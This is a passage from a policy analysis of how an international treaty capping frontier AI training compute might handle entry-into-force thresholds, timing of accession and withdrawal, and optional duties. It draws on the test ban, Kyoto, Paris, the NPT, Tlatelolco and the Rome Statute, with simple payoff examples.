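Under a share threshold, a treaty takes effect only when the ratifying states together account for a set share of the activity, such as 80 per cent of the copper trade for the International Copper Study Group. This keeps states from being bound while most of the activity continues elsewhere. The larger a state's share, the more power it has to block the treaty. Drafters often also require a minimum number of states, so that two or three large ones cannot bring the treaty into force by themselves.

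Naming the states that must join gives the firmest assurance, since each named state knows that the others will take on the duties at the same time. It also gives each of them, however small, a veto over the treaty's entry into force. The list can be short. *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) cites the whaling convention, which required six ratifications, including those of the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

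### The test ban's forty-four states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. The list consists of the states that took part in that year's session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and had nuclear research or power reactors. It therefore includes many countries that had reactors but no nuclear weapons.

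Thirty years later, 179 states have ratified the test ban treaty, but it still binds none of them. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it enters into force are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the position of the United States, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. Tonga ratified in July 2026, but it isn't one of the 44, so the treaty is no closer to entering into force.

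The drafters foresaw some delay and let the ratifying states hold conferences on how to speed up ratification. These conferences decide by consensus, and the treaty gives them no power to shorten the list of required states. In a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supporters of the treaty regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the required states that had not ratified.

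Getting all 44 states to ratify is hard even if nearly all are willing. If each had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, all 44 would do so only 41 per cent of the time. In practice the decisions are linked, which can lower the odds further, because one state's refusal gives its rivals a reason to refuse.

The treaty has still achieved something. More than 90 per cent of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are working, and states have carried out fewer than twelve nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. But until it enters into force, nobody can use its on-site inspections and states have no legal duty to share monitoring data, as Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* explains. States refrain from testing under voluntary moratoria, which have looked weaker since October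 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing and President Putin said that Russia would follow if it did. An AI treaty with a similar list of states that must ratify it first could end up with a network that detects large data centres but no right to inspect them.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after 55 parties to the underlying climate convention had joined, including industrialised states that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia about 17 per cent, so neither could block the Protocol alone. But after the United States rejected it in 2001, the other industrialised states could reach only about 47 per cent without Russia, so Russia could then block the Protocol, although the text did not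 single it out.

Russia used its position to bargain. It ratified the Kyoto Protocol in November 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the Protocol entered into force in February 2005. Compliance would require little of Russia, since its emissions had fallen by about a third with the collapse of Soviet industry, but the threshold still weighted Russia by its 1990 emissions.

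The Paris Agreement of 2015 also required 55 parties accounting for 55 per cent of emissions, but it counted global emissions. States producing more than 45 per cent could have blocked it by staying out. China produced about 20 per cent and the United States about 18 per cent, so the two could not have blocked it by themselves. Both joined on the same day in September 2016. States met the threshold in October, ten months after adopting the text, and the agreement entered into force in November.

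The wider base made Paris harder to block, but it probably explains little of how quickly the agreement took effect. Each party sets its own emissions target under Paris, so ratifying commits a government to much less than it did under Kyoto. A strict AI ceiling would be closer to Kyoto in how much it commits governments to. The joint American and Chinese ratification is easier to copy, because two rivals can agree to deposit their documents together whatever the treaty's threshold.

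### How a minimum changes the incentives

A minimum can increase membership as well as reassure early joiners. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why states that could free ride would agree to a rule that constrains them. In their model, states first choose the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. The coalition is larger than it would be without the rule, though some states may still stay out.

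The twenty-state example, in which each state that restrained itself lost 4.5 and gave every state, itself included, 1, shows why. Without a minimum, the treaty settled at five members. Suppose instead that it binds nobody until all twenty have ratified. If the other nineteen join, a state that stays out gets 0, because the treaty never takes effect, rather than the 19 it would have gained from their restraint. Joining gets it 15.5, so all twenty states have a reason to join.

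If the treaty requires at least twelve members, exactly twelve states join and receive 7.5 each, while the eight outsiders receive 12 each. A thirteenth state stays out because joining would give it only 8.5 instead of 12. A state that doesn't yet know whether it will be inside or outside can expect 9.3 from a minimum of twelve and 15.5 from a minimum of twenty, so at the drafting stage every state prefers the higher minimum.

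The weak point is the assumption that the others would do nothing. If nineteen states have ratified and the twentieth refuses, the nineteen could sign a new treaty without the clause and gain 14.5 each, and the holdout would still get 19. Kohnz answers that the remaining states could not sustain such broad cooperation, because stable coalitions in these models are very small. In the example, the nineteen would shrink to five, leaving the holdout with 5. Joining then beats refusing as long as the minimum is at least ten, since a treaty with ten members gives each of them 5.5. The logic is sound, but governments that have already passed the laws and built the monitoring system might well keep cooperating for some years, and a patient holdout could count on that.

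A high quota carries a different danger in Kohnz's own model, where each state learns how much it would lose from restraint only after the negotiators have fixed the quota. If every state would lose less than the world would gain from that state's restraint, a quota of 100 per cent is generally best. If some states would lose more, they never join, and a high quota keeps the treaty from taking effect. The best quota is then the lowest one that willing states will still accept. In the twenty-state example, the world's gain from one state's restraint is 20. A government convinced that leadership in AI will decide its survival could easily put its loss above that, and nobody can tell during the talks whether a later government will think the same.

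Kohnz finds that when some states will never join, the expected total gain is lower if states ratify one after another than if they ratify at the same time. Some willing states hold back after seeing earlier decisions, for instance because the quota is already filled and the treaty will start without them.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), groups voted on how many members a coalition needed, and then each player decided whether to join. When the best outcome required everyone to contribute, coalitions formed most of the time, and most included every player. When contributions from half the group were enough, coalitions formed in just over half the trials. The efficient half-sized coalition formed in 23 per cent of trials, and the full group joined in 18 per cent, although the extra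 contributions were wasted. After a group had voted for the half-sized minimum, the coalition formed only about half the time.

McEvoy and his co-authors attribute this to a dislike of inequality. Some players would rather lose money than contribute while others free-ride. A frontier AI treaty resembles the half-sized case, since the restraint of two or three states may achieve nearly everything. But their parliaments may object to a treaty that requires nothing of other countries. The behavior of students playing for small sums is weak evidence of how parliaments would act, but the US Senate made the same complaint about Kyoto, which set no emissions limits for developing countries.

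### A threshold weighted by compute

For frontier AI, compute is the natural measure for weighting each state's ratification. If the treaty takes effect once the ratifying states hold a set share of the world's AI computing power, a state with share *s* can block any threshold above 1 − *s* by staying out, because the other states together hold only 1 − *s*.

Estimates from 2025 put the United States' share at about 75 per cent, China's at about 15 per cent and all other states' combined share at about 10 per cent. These figures are old for such a fast-growing industry and are used here only to illustrate the arithmetic. With these shares, the United States can block any threshold above 25 per cent by staying out, China can block any above 85 per cent, and the other states together can block any above 90 per cent.

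| Threshold | States that must ratify | Groups that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | None in particular | The United States alone, or China with all the others |
| Above 25%, up to 75% | The United States | The United States alone |
| Above 75%, up to 85% | The United States | The United States with China, or with enough of the others |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | The United States and China | The two alone |
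| Above 90% | The United States, China and some of the others | Only a group that includes all three |

Copying the climate formula of 55 states and 55 per cent would therefore be a mistake, because the United States and 54 small states could bring the treaty into force without China. The United States could block the treaty by staying out, but it would have no assurance that China would join. It would probably delay its own ratification until China had ratified, exactly as it would without a threshold.

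A threshold that requires both leaders and nobody else must be between 85 and 90 per cent. That range is only 5 points wide, which is China's share minus the combined share of all the other states. If the others' combined share overtook China's, no threshold could require only the two leaders, because any threshold high enough to require China would also require some of the others.

As with Kyoto, one state's refusal can also give another state a veto. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the treaty can start without China, because the remaining states hold 85 per cent. But once China has refused, any other state with more than 5 per cent can block the treaty and demand concessions in return for joining.

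### Whose compute, and measured when

A few percentage points of compute can decide who holds a veto, so how to measure it would be a political fight. One choice is whether to count chips by location or by owner. Suppose 8 of the 75 points credited to the United States are in American companies' data centres abroad. Counted by location, the United States has 67 per cent, China 15 and the others 18. No threshold could then require both the United States and China without also requiring some of the others.

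Another choice is whether to count all chips or only those used for training, since many chips run finished models for customers and a ceiling on training would not concern them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a related disagreement over whether limits on a model should count only the computing used in its initial training or also the computing used to improve and run it. States would also have to trust each other's numbers, even though a government has reason to overstate its share if it wants a veto, or to hide chips if it wants the treaty to start without it.

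Vague drafting makes it harder to tell when a threshold has been met. The Montreal Protocol required ratifications covering two thirds of "estimated global consumption" of the controlled substances in 1986, but didn't define the phrase. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General announced entry into force only after information from the parties confirmed that they had passed the threshold. Those parties agreed on the chemistry and had no serious dispute over the figures, but rivals in AI might not agree so readily.

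Kyoto avoided the problem by using 1990 figures that governments had reported by the day they adopted the text. A fixed table of compute would settle arguments in the same way, but would go out of date much faster. If China's stock of compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year and everyone else's doubled, after four years the United States would have about 62 per cent, China 30 and the others 8. A treaty with an 80 per cent threshold could then start without China under the old table, but not under current figures. These growth rates are invented, but four years is not long for a treaty, since Kyoto took more than seven to enter into force.

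Drafters could have the shares recalculated every year until the treaty takes effect. This keeps the weights current, but it lets a state gain or lose a veto while others are still ratifying. For a treaty that depends on two states joining, naming them is simpler. The names could also become outdated if a third state catches up, but everyone knows what the condition is.

### AI drafts with and without the two leaders

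*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that bans AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which European Union law assumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so two small states such as Barbados and Luxembourg could bring it into force.

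An early start has some value because the parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the cap, set up a hotline and negotiate an agency to verify compliance. They would also have to report their large concentrations of advanced chips, although the draft doesn't say what counts as large. But two states without frontier developers would give up almost nothing and make almost no difference to the risk. With such a low threshold, a state with a serious AI industry would face the full ban as soon as it joined, with no assurance that any competitor would follow, so it would have more reason to stay out than a state without one.

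Changing the clause to require, for example, ten ratifications including those of the United States and China would reverse this. Neither of the two leading countries would have to stop alone, and only two named states would hold vetoes, instead of the test ban's 44. Either government could still use its veto to demand concessions on trade or chips, as Russia did with Kyoto, or never ratify. That risk seems worth accepting for a ceiling on frontier training, because a ceiling that leaves out one of the two is unlikely to bind the other for long. Hotlines and reporting rules would be better placed in a separate agreement that requires few ratifications, because smaller groups can benefit from them immediately.

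Some older treaties separate ratification from entry into force. The constitution of the UN's industrial development organisation required eighty states to ratify, consult each other and then notify the depositary that they had agreed to bring it into force. In an AI treaty, the United States and China could ratify first, check each other's declared data centres under an interim arrangement, and bring the ceiling into force only when both were satisfied. The extra step would also give either country another chance to back out.

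A threshold protects a state only until the treaty enters into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force. A treaty that required both leading states to join could therefore still bind one after the other left, unless the text said otherwise.

This gap matters for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. Developers could train models with more than a set amount of compute only under rigorous oversight, with audits of the models and of the developers' information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could then pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

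That makes joining less burdensome than under Miotti's ban, and a low threshold easier to accept. But if the treaty had started without China, an order to pause would stop American developers and leave Chinese ones free to continue, just when the institutes thought the technology most dangerous. The network would face heavy pressure not to give the order. One remedy is to start the audits after a handful of ratifications but make pause orders binding only while both the United States and China are parties.

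## Clauses that let each state choose when to join, start and leave

A "sovereign timing clause" is any clause that lets a state decide for itself when it becomes bound, when a particular duty starts for it, or when it leaves. The term is descriptive and not established in law. Such a clause differs from an entry-into-force threshold, which makes one state's start depend on what other states do. The main kinds are accession with no deadline, a waiver that brings the duties into effect, a delayed start for one duty, provisional application, and withdrawal on notice. Any of them may persuade a state to join when it would otherwise have stayed out, or may only let a willing state delay. A list of joining dates rarely shows which happened.

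### Accession with no deadline

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It bars parties without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and parties with nuclear weapons from helping others do so. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, after 43 states had ratified it, and any other state has been free to join since. It now has about 190 parties, so more than three quarters joined later, though many of those were not yet independent in 1970.

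China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and France in August, 22 years after it took effect. They lost little by waiting. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and both had done so, so they could keep their weapons whether they joined in 1970 or in 1992. Open accession probably didn't persuade either government to join, but it allowed them to do so when they chose.

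India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear-weapon state. It could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did around the time it acceded in 1991. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never signed the treaty.

An AI treaty would need a similar rule about what late joiners may keep. If each state keeps whatever models it has on the day it joins, as Corvia does in the invented treaty, a state gains by training the largest model it can before joining. Setting the cutoff at a fixed date in the past removes that gain. But a state that exceeds the treaty's limit after that date must destroy something valuable to join, and it may stay out for good, like India.

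States also waited for one another before ratifying the NPT. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed in 1968 and 1969, and all five ratified on 2 May 1975. They belonged to Euratom, a European nuclear authority with its own inspectors, and first wanted to settle how its inspections would fit with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Japan, which signed in 1970, followed in 1976. The lack of a deadline probably did help here, because these industrial states were able to build a bomb, and a government pressed to decide in 1970 might have refused to join.

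### A waiver that switches on the duties

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature on 14 February 1967 and bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, let a state ratify without being bound. Under Article 28, the treaty would take effect only once every state in the region had ratified it, the outside powers had ratified two protocols, and inspection agreements with the IAEA were in place. But any state could waive these conditions for itself and be bound at once, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*.

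A treaty that lets each state waive the conditions for entry into force has no single starting date. For the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* gives 22 April 1968, when El Salvador joined Mexico in ratifying the treaty and waiving the conditions. The Federation of American Scientists gives 25 April 1969, when Barbados did the same, bringing the total to eleven states.

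Most of the dates below come from the *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995) by OPANAL, the agency that runs the treaty. Cuba's signature date comes from the Federation, and ECOLEX, a database of environmental law, records its later ratification.

| State | Signed | Ratified | Bound since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 14 February 1967 | 20 September 1967 | 20 September 1967, for its own part |
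| Brazil | 9 May 1967 | 29 January 1968 | 30 May 1994 |
| Chile | 14 February 1967 | 9 October 1974 | 18 January 1994 |
| Argentina | 27 September 1967 | 18 January 1994 | 18 January 1994 |
| Cuba | 25 March 1995 | 23 October 2002 | 23 October 2002 |

For 26 years after ratifying, Brazil owed at most the weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Chile was in the same position for 19 years. Argentina didn't ratify until 1994, yet it became bound on the same day as Chile and four months before Brazil. Ratifying early without the waiver seems to have made no difference to when a state became bound.

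OPANAL instead credits a change to the treaty's inspection rules with bringing the three states in. The original text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, let any party that suspected another demand a special inspection, which the treaty's own council had to arrange. Inspectors were to have full and free access, and their report went to every party. In August 1992 the parties left such inspections to the IAEA and barred recipients of a state's special reports from sharing them without that state's consent. Argentina and Brazil had meanwhile set up a joint agency to check each other's nuclear material. OPANAL had an interest in presenting the treaty as a success, but the dates fit its account.

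The waiver mainly helped the willing states. Without it, the treaty would have bound nobody until Cuba ratified in 2002, 35 years after it opened for signature. The zone would still extend beyond the early starters' own territories into the surrounding ocean only when all the original conditions were met. But these states had a working agency and inspection agreements decades before the holdouts joined, so the holdouts could enter a system that was already running.

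A frontier AI treaty could copy this waiver. Until the United States and China had both ratified, the ceiling on training would bind only states that waived that condition, and those states could start reporting and inspections among themselves. The weakness is that the first states to waive it might be those with the least to give up, as happened with Latin America's nuclear weapons ban. OPANAL describes Argentina and Brazil as the region's two most advanced states in nuclear technology in 1967, and they were among the last to accept the ban.

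### A delayed start for one duty

Article 124 of the International Criminal Court's 1998 Rome Statute let a state declare on joining that, for seven years, it did not accept the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. The Court kept its jurisdiction over genocide and crimes against humanity. The state could withdraw the declaration at any time but could not renew it.

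Negotiators agreed on Article 124 of the Rome Statute at the very end of the conference. France and the United States wanted the Court to need the consent of a suspect's state in most cases. Britain proposed an optional protocol that would exempt hesitant states for ten years, with extensions. Germany responded by proposing a non-renewable three-year exemption for war crimes only. As Syniuk (2025) recounts in *Declaration under Article 124 of the Rome Statute*, negotiators reworked the German proposal into the final text to attract hesitant states, especially France.

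France made an Article 124 declaration in 2000 and withdrew it on 13 August 2008, less than a year before it would have expired (Assembly of States Parties to the Rome Statute, *Chair's Background paper on Article 124*, 2015). Colombia's ran its full term, from November 2002 to October 2009. Human Rights Watch (2002) reported that the Colombian public had not known about the declaration and warned that it looked like a prelude to impunity. Ukraine became the third state to make one when it joined the Court on 1 January 2025. The Court had 125 parties by then, so few states had wanted the delay.

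The strongest evidence that the clause brought in a member comes from Ukraine. Its leaders had long meant to ratify only after the war with Russia, because the military feared prosecution over its own strikes. *Why Is Ukraine Ratifying the Rome Statute With an Article 124 Caveat?* (Koval and Soldatenko, 2024) reports that the exemption was instrumental in winning enough support inside the government and parliament. But Ukraine had also promised the European Union that it would ratify, so the clause may have changed only the date. For France, the drafting history shows that other states thought a concession was necessary. The United States had also pressed for limits but never joined.

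The clause also stayed in force after the parties agreed to delete it in November 2015. The deletion takes effect only after seven eighths of them ratify it, which would be 110 of 125. The Coalition for the ICC's *Ukraine becomes the 125th State Party to the ICC Rome Statute* notes that this had not happened when Ukraine joined. Ukraine therefore used the exemption nine years after the parties had agreed to abolish it. Germany, whose proposal lay behind the article, ratified the deletion only in September 2023, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 124 of the Rome Statute*. At a review conference in 2010, one delegation had suggested writing an expiry date into the article, which would have avoided the problem.

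Its wording is also disputed. Ukraine exempted only its own nationals, but some scholars read "by its nationals or on its territory" as meaning that a state can't exempt one without the other. The declaration would then also shield Russians accused of war crimes in Ukraine, the opposite of what Kyiv wants. The judges have not yet ruled on the question.

For frontier AI, a delay of this kind would suit duties that can wait, such as paying for damage done by a country's AI agents, but not the ceiling. A leading developer exempt for seven years would be as free to exceed the ceiling as a non-member, yet could still vote at meetings. The Montreal Protocol's ten-year grace period was also a delayed start, though its drafters decided who qualified.

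### Applying a treaty early

Provisional application lets a state take on a treaty's duties before the treaty enters into force for it, and the arrangement can last for decades. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in 2013, during the month before it formally became a party. Provisional application does little to win over reluctant states, because a government must already want the treaty before it will agree to apply it early.

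Governments also have reason to be careful with provisional application. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally. It never ratified the treaty, but in 2014 arbitrators ordered it to pay about $50 billion under the treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. In an AI treaty, the ceiling would be a poor duty to apply provisionally, because a state could drop it just by notifying the others, and a rival that had held back would get little or no warning.

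### Why a state waits

A government that can choose when to join may delay even if it expects to gain from joining. Suppose a state thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or only mildly so. By joining, it gains 10 if the danger is great and loses 6 in forgone progress if the danger is small. Joining now is then worth 2 on average, which is better than never joining.

But suppose the state will know the answer in two years. If it waits, it can join only if the danger turns out to be great, though two years without protection would lower the treaty's value in that case from 10 to 8. On average, waiting is worth 4, twice as much as joining now. The state would join at once only if delay destroyed more than 60 per cent of the treaty's value. Some people think delay would do that much damage, because the dangerous systems might arrive first, but a government that believed this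 would be unlikely to put the chance of great danger at one half.

A state also waits if it expects to be in a stronger position later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. A ceiling agreed today might preserve that gap, so China has a reason to negotiate after it has caught up. The United States may expect the gap to widen and prefer to negotiate then. Both could therefore delay, even though their expectations conflict.

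One state's delay then leads others to delay. Suppose the United States loses 3 units from restraint for each year that China is unrestrained, and China says it will decide in two years. An American government that joined now would lose 6 units and gain nothing in return, so it waits too, even if it has no doubts about the danger. When the two years are up, China sees that the United States is still outside the treaty and has a new reason to hold back. Joining can spread too. In Wagner's estimates for the Montreal Protocol, each ratification hastened the next.

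Drafters can discourage delay by reserving a benefit for founding members or by setting a fixed date for a penalty to start. Without either, a timing clause rewards waiting. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave early members seats on its council, and the Montreal Protocol's trade ban started on a fixed date.

### How long treaties take, and how fast AI moves

The table shows how long five treaties took to enter into force after opening for signature. The last column divides that time by seven months, the estimated gap between American and Chinese models, to show how many times the second-placed country could have closed a gap of that size before the treaty bound any state.

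| Treaty | Opened | In force | Months | Multiples of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 | 2.9 |
| High Seas Treaty | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 | 4.0 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | September 2017 | January 2021 | 40 | 5.7 |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | March 1980 | February 1987 | 83 | 11.9 |

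The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, counts as a quick success. It got the sixty ratifications it needed in two years, as reported in AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025), though negotiating the text had taken nearly two decades. The 28 months from opening for signature to entry into force included a waiting period of about four months after the sixtieth ratification, which drafters in a hurry could cut.

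A developer could build two gigawatt-scale data centres, one after the other, in the time the High Seas Treaty took to enter into force. Finke reports that the fastest planned build at that scale, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, will take twelve months, and that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four. A ceiling set in units of compute would also have become less restrictive in that time, because better methods and data let developers train a stronger model with the same computing power.

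The fastest treaty in the table needed only three ratifications, by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and all three governments wanted it. A ceiling that only the United States and China had to ratify could enter into force as quickly if both were willing. But a low threshold doesn't guarantee speed. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications and has been slow to get them.

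### Leaving

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and gives other parties no power to overrule that judgement. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after inspectors had found it in breach. The UN Security Council called on it to reconsider. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the notice ran out.

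On 10 January 2003, North Korea ended the suspension of its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and claimed that it needed only one more day's notice. The parties still disagree about whether it left lawfully. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

The notice period worked the first time North Korea announced its withdrawal, because it gave other governments three months to bargain. The second time, they had almost no time, because North Korea in effect counted the days that had already passed under its earlier notice. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a state that suspends its notice to restart the full period if it later decides to leave.

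The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but these rules delayed its exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. The country rejoined in February 2021, about fifteen weeks later. It gave notice again in January 2025 and left a year later. Because accession stays open and exit requires only written notice, a large state can leave and rejoin with each change of government. A fifteen-week gap hardly matters for emissions, which build up over decades, but it could be long enough to finish a training run that exceeds an AI treaty's ceiling.

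In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined. The treaty requires six months' notice, and if the departing state is at war when the notice ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not free itself from the treaty by giving notice. A clause meant to keep states in the treaty during a war may have given the other five a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

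The United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, citing threats from parties the treaty didn't bind. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and President Bush said it stopped his government from protecting Americans against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Finke considers this treaty similar to an AI limit because both sides gave up a possible military advantage in a technology that was still developing.

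### Does easy exit make joining easier?

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer has argued that an exit clause works like insurance. A government that can leave if things go badly will accept a treaty, or a stricter version of one, that it would otherwise refuse. He adds that if leaving is too easy, governments can't rely on one another to stay.

For example, suppose the state that was deciding whether to wait can join now and leave after two years if the danger turns out to be small. It would then have lost only 1.

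| Choice | If the danger is great | If it is small | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join now, no exit | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Wait two years, then decide | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Join now, cheap exit | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |

If a state can easily leave a treaty, joining now is better than waiting, because the state can learn as a member. But its rival can easily leave too. If the rival's departure would make the treaty worthless, and the rival is more likely than not to leave even when the danger is great, waiting is better. The argument for joining early therefore holds only while each state trusts the others to stay when the danger is great.

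The record doesn't settle whether exit clauses lead more states to join a treaty. The NPT allows exit on three months' notice and has about 190 parties, but nearly every state has joined the UN Charter, which has no withdrawal clause. Drafters also include exit clauses where they expect states to be reluctant, so a simple comparison of membership would be misleading even if it showed a pattern. Finke cites a study by Koremenos and Nau of withdrawal clauses in 86 agreements for the argument that such clauses encourage states to take part, but the only finding he takes from it is that a four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile.

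Ukraine's case counts against the claim. According to Koval and Soldatenko, Russia reportedly demanded in the 2022 peace talks that Ukraine drop its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction and not ratify the Rome Statute. Under the article on withdrawal, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a member needs a year to leave and must still cooperate with investigations that began while it was bound. Ukraine benefited from this difficulty of leaving, because ratifying made the concession Russia wanted much harder to give.

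Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Venezuela and Chad have given notice that they will withdraw. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, has published a joint appeal for them to cancel their notices before the year is up.

States seldom use exit clauses. In Finke's survey, no party had left the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol, and only one had left the NPT. The landmine and missile-defence cases suggest that states leave when restraint exposes them to someone outside the treaty. A frontier AI treaty with a capable outsider would put its members in that position from the first day. An easy exit clause might well help such a treaty get signatures, and states would probably use it more than they have used the NPT's.

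### Two ways out of an AI limit

Two recent proposals for limiting AI treat exit very differently. Finke imagines the NATO states and China agreeing to cap training compute, while some outsiders keep a lesser ability to build frontier systems. He distinguishes a condition for relaxing the cap from a condition for ending the agreement, and notes that the treaties he surveyed specify only how an unhappy member may leave, not what would count as success.

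Finke's agreement lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation works out the conditions for safely raising the cap, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties can't agree on these conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party can also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke bases the four months on the fastest data centre build. If an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leaders, members should be free to respond before it finishes building its data centre.

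The other proposal is an annotated draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone. Article XV of the treaty takes its wording about extraordinary events and supreme interests from the NPT, but a state gains very little by withdrawing under it.

| | Finke | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
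| Duration | Five years, with a possible two more | Unlimited |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Before leaving | No special duties | Hand over or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, under supervision |
| After leaving | Free of the cap | Other parties may still act against work on superintelligence |

The law of treaties releases a withdrawing state from its obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, as this draft does. It is hard to get a state to agree to such a term. In the waiting example, a government that must give up its chips to leave might lose 8, more than the 6 it loses by staying in a treaty it no longer wants. It would therefore stay in, and joining now would again be worth 2, less than waiting. The draft makes most sense if leading governments already fear superintelligence and outsiders can't get advanced chips anyway, since staying out would then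 offer little.

Finke's version requires much less of a government, but the other parties bear the risk. The four-month notice period is more than half of the estimated American lead over China, but a cap on training doesn't stop a state from building data centres. A member could prepare during its notice period and start a huge training run the day after it ends. Finke warns that developers who expect the cap to expire would use the time before then to prepare. The fixed term also gives great power to any party that must consent to an extension, because the country most confident of winning a race could end the agreement by refusing. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

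A treaty could adopt the draft's twelve-month notice period without requiring the departing state to surrender its chips. During that period, inspectors would stay, and the state could not start new large training runs or bring new clusters into use. The other members would have time to react, and the departing state would keep its chips, so a hesitant government would still see some value in the withdrawal clause.

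A treaty on frontier AI would also have to settle what happens to the states that remain when one leaves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, allowed any party to end it for all of them from the end of 1936 onward by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936. If a ceiling that depends on the United States and China had the same rule, neither would stay bound after the other left.

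## Clauses that let a state choose which duties to accept

A state that objects to one part of a treaty can still join or remain a party if the text lets it decline that part. Drafters have several legal devices for this. Attentive governments could end up with the same duties under different devices, but the devices differ in which duties bind a government that joins the main treaty and then does nothing, perhaps because its ministries disagree.

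| Device | What a party must do to use it | Position of a party that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in declaration | Declare that it accepts the extra duty | Free of the duty |
| Optional protocol | Ratify a second treaty | Free of the duty |
| Opt-out | Declare that it refuses the duty | Bound by the duty |
| Reservation | Declare an exception, normally on joining | Bound by the duty |

An optional protocol has its own parties, threshold for entry into force and exit clause, so a state can leave the protocol and stay in the main treaty. An opt-out differs from a reservation because the negotiators wrote the exception into the treaty text, so the other parties have already agreed to it.

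The UN Convention against Torture of 1984 lets states opt out of one duty and opt in to another. Its committee can investigate reports of systematic torture in any party that didn't opt out on joining, and fewer than twenty of about 175 parties have an opt-out in force. It can hear complaints from individuals only against parties that have opted in, and about seventy have. The two duties aren't equally burdensome, so the default explains only part of the gap. But Galbraith (2013) argues in *Treaty Options* that framing strongly affects such choices, in ways that rational-actor theories of government don't predict. Climate Home News' *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* cites her finding that few states accept the World Court's jurisdiction when a treaty makes it an opt-in. Negotiators may also choose opt-ins for the duties that states like least, which would produce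 low acceptance whatever the framing.

### The dispute over private companies

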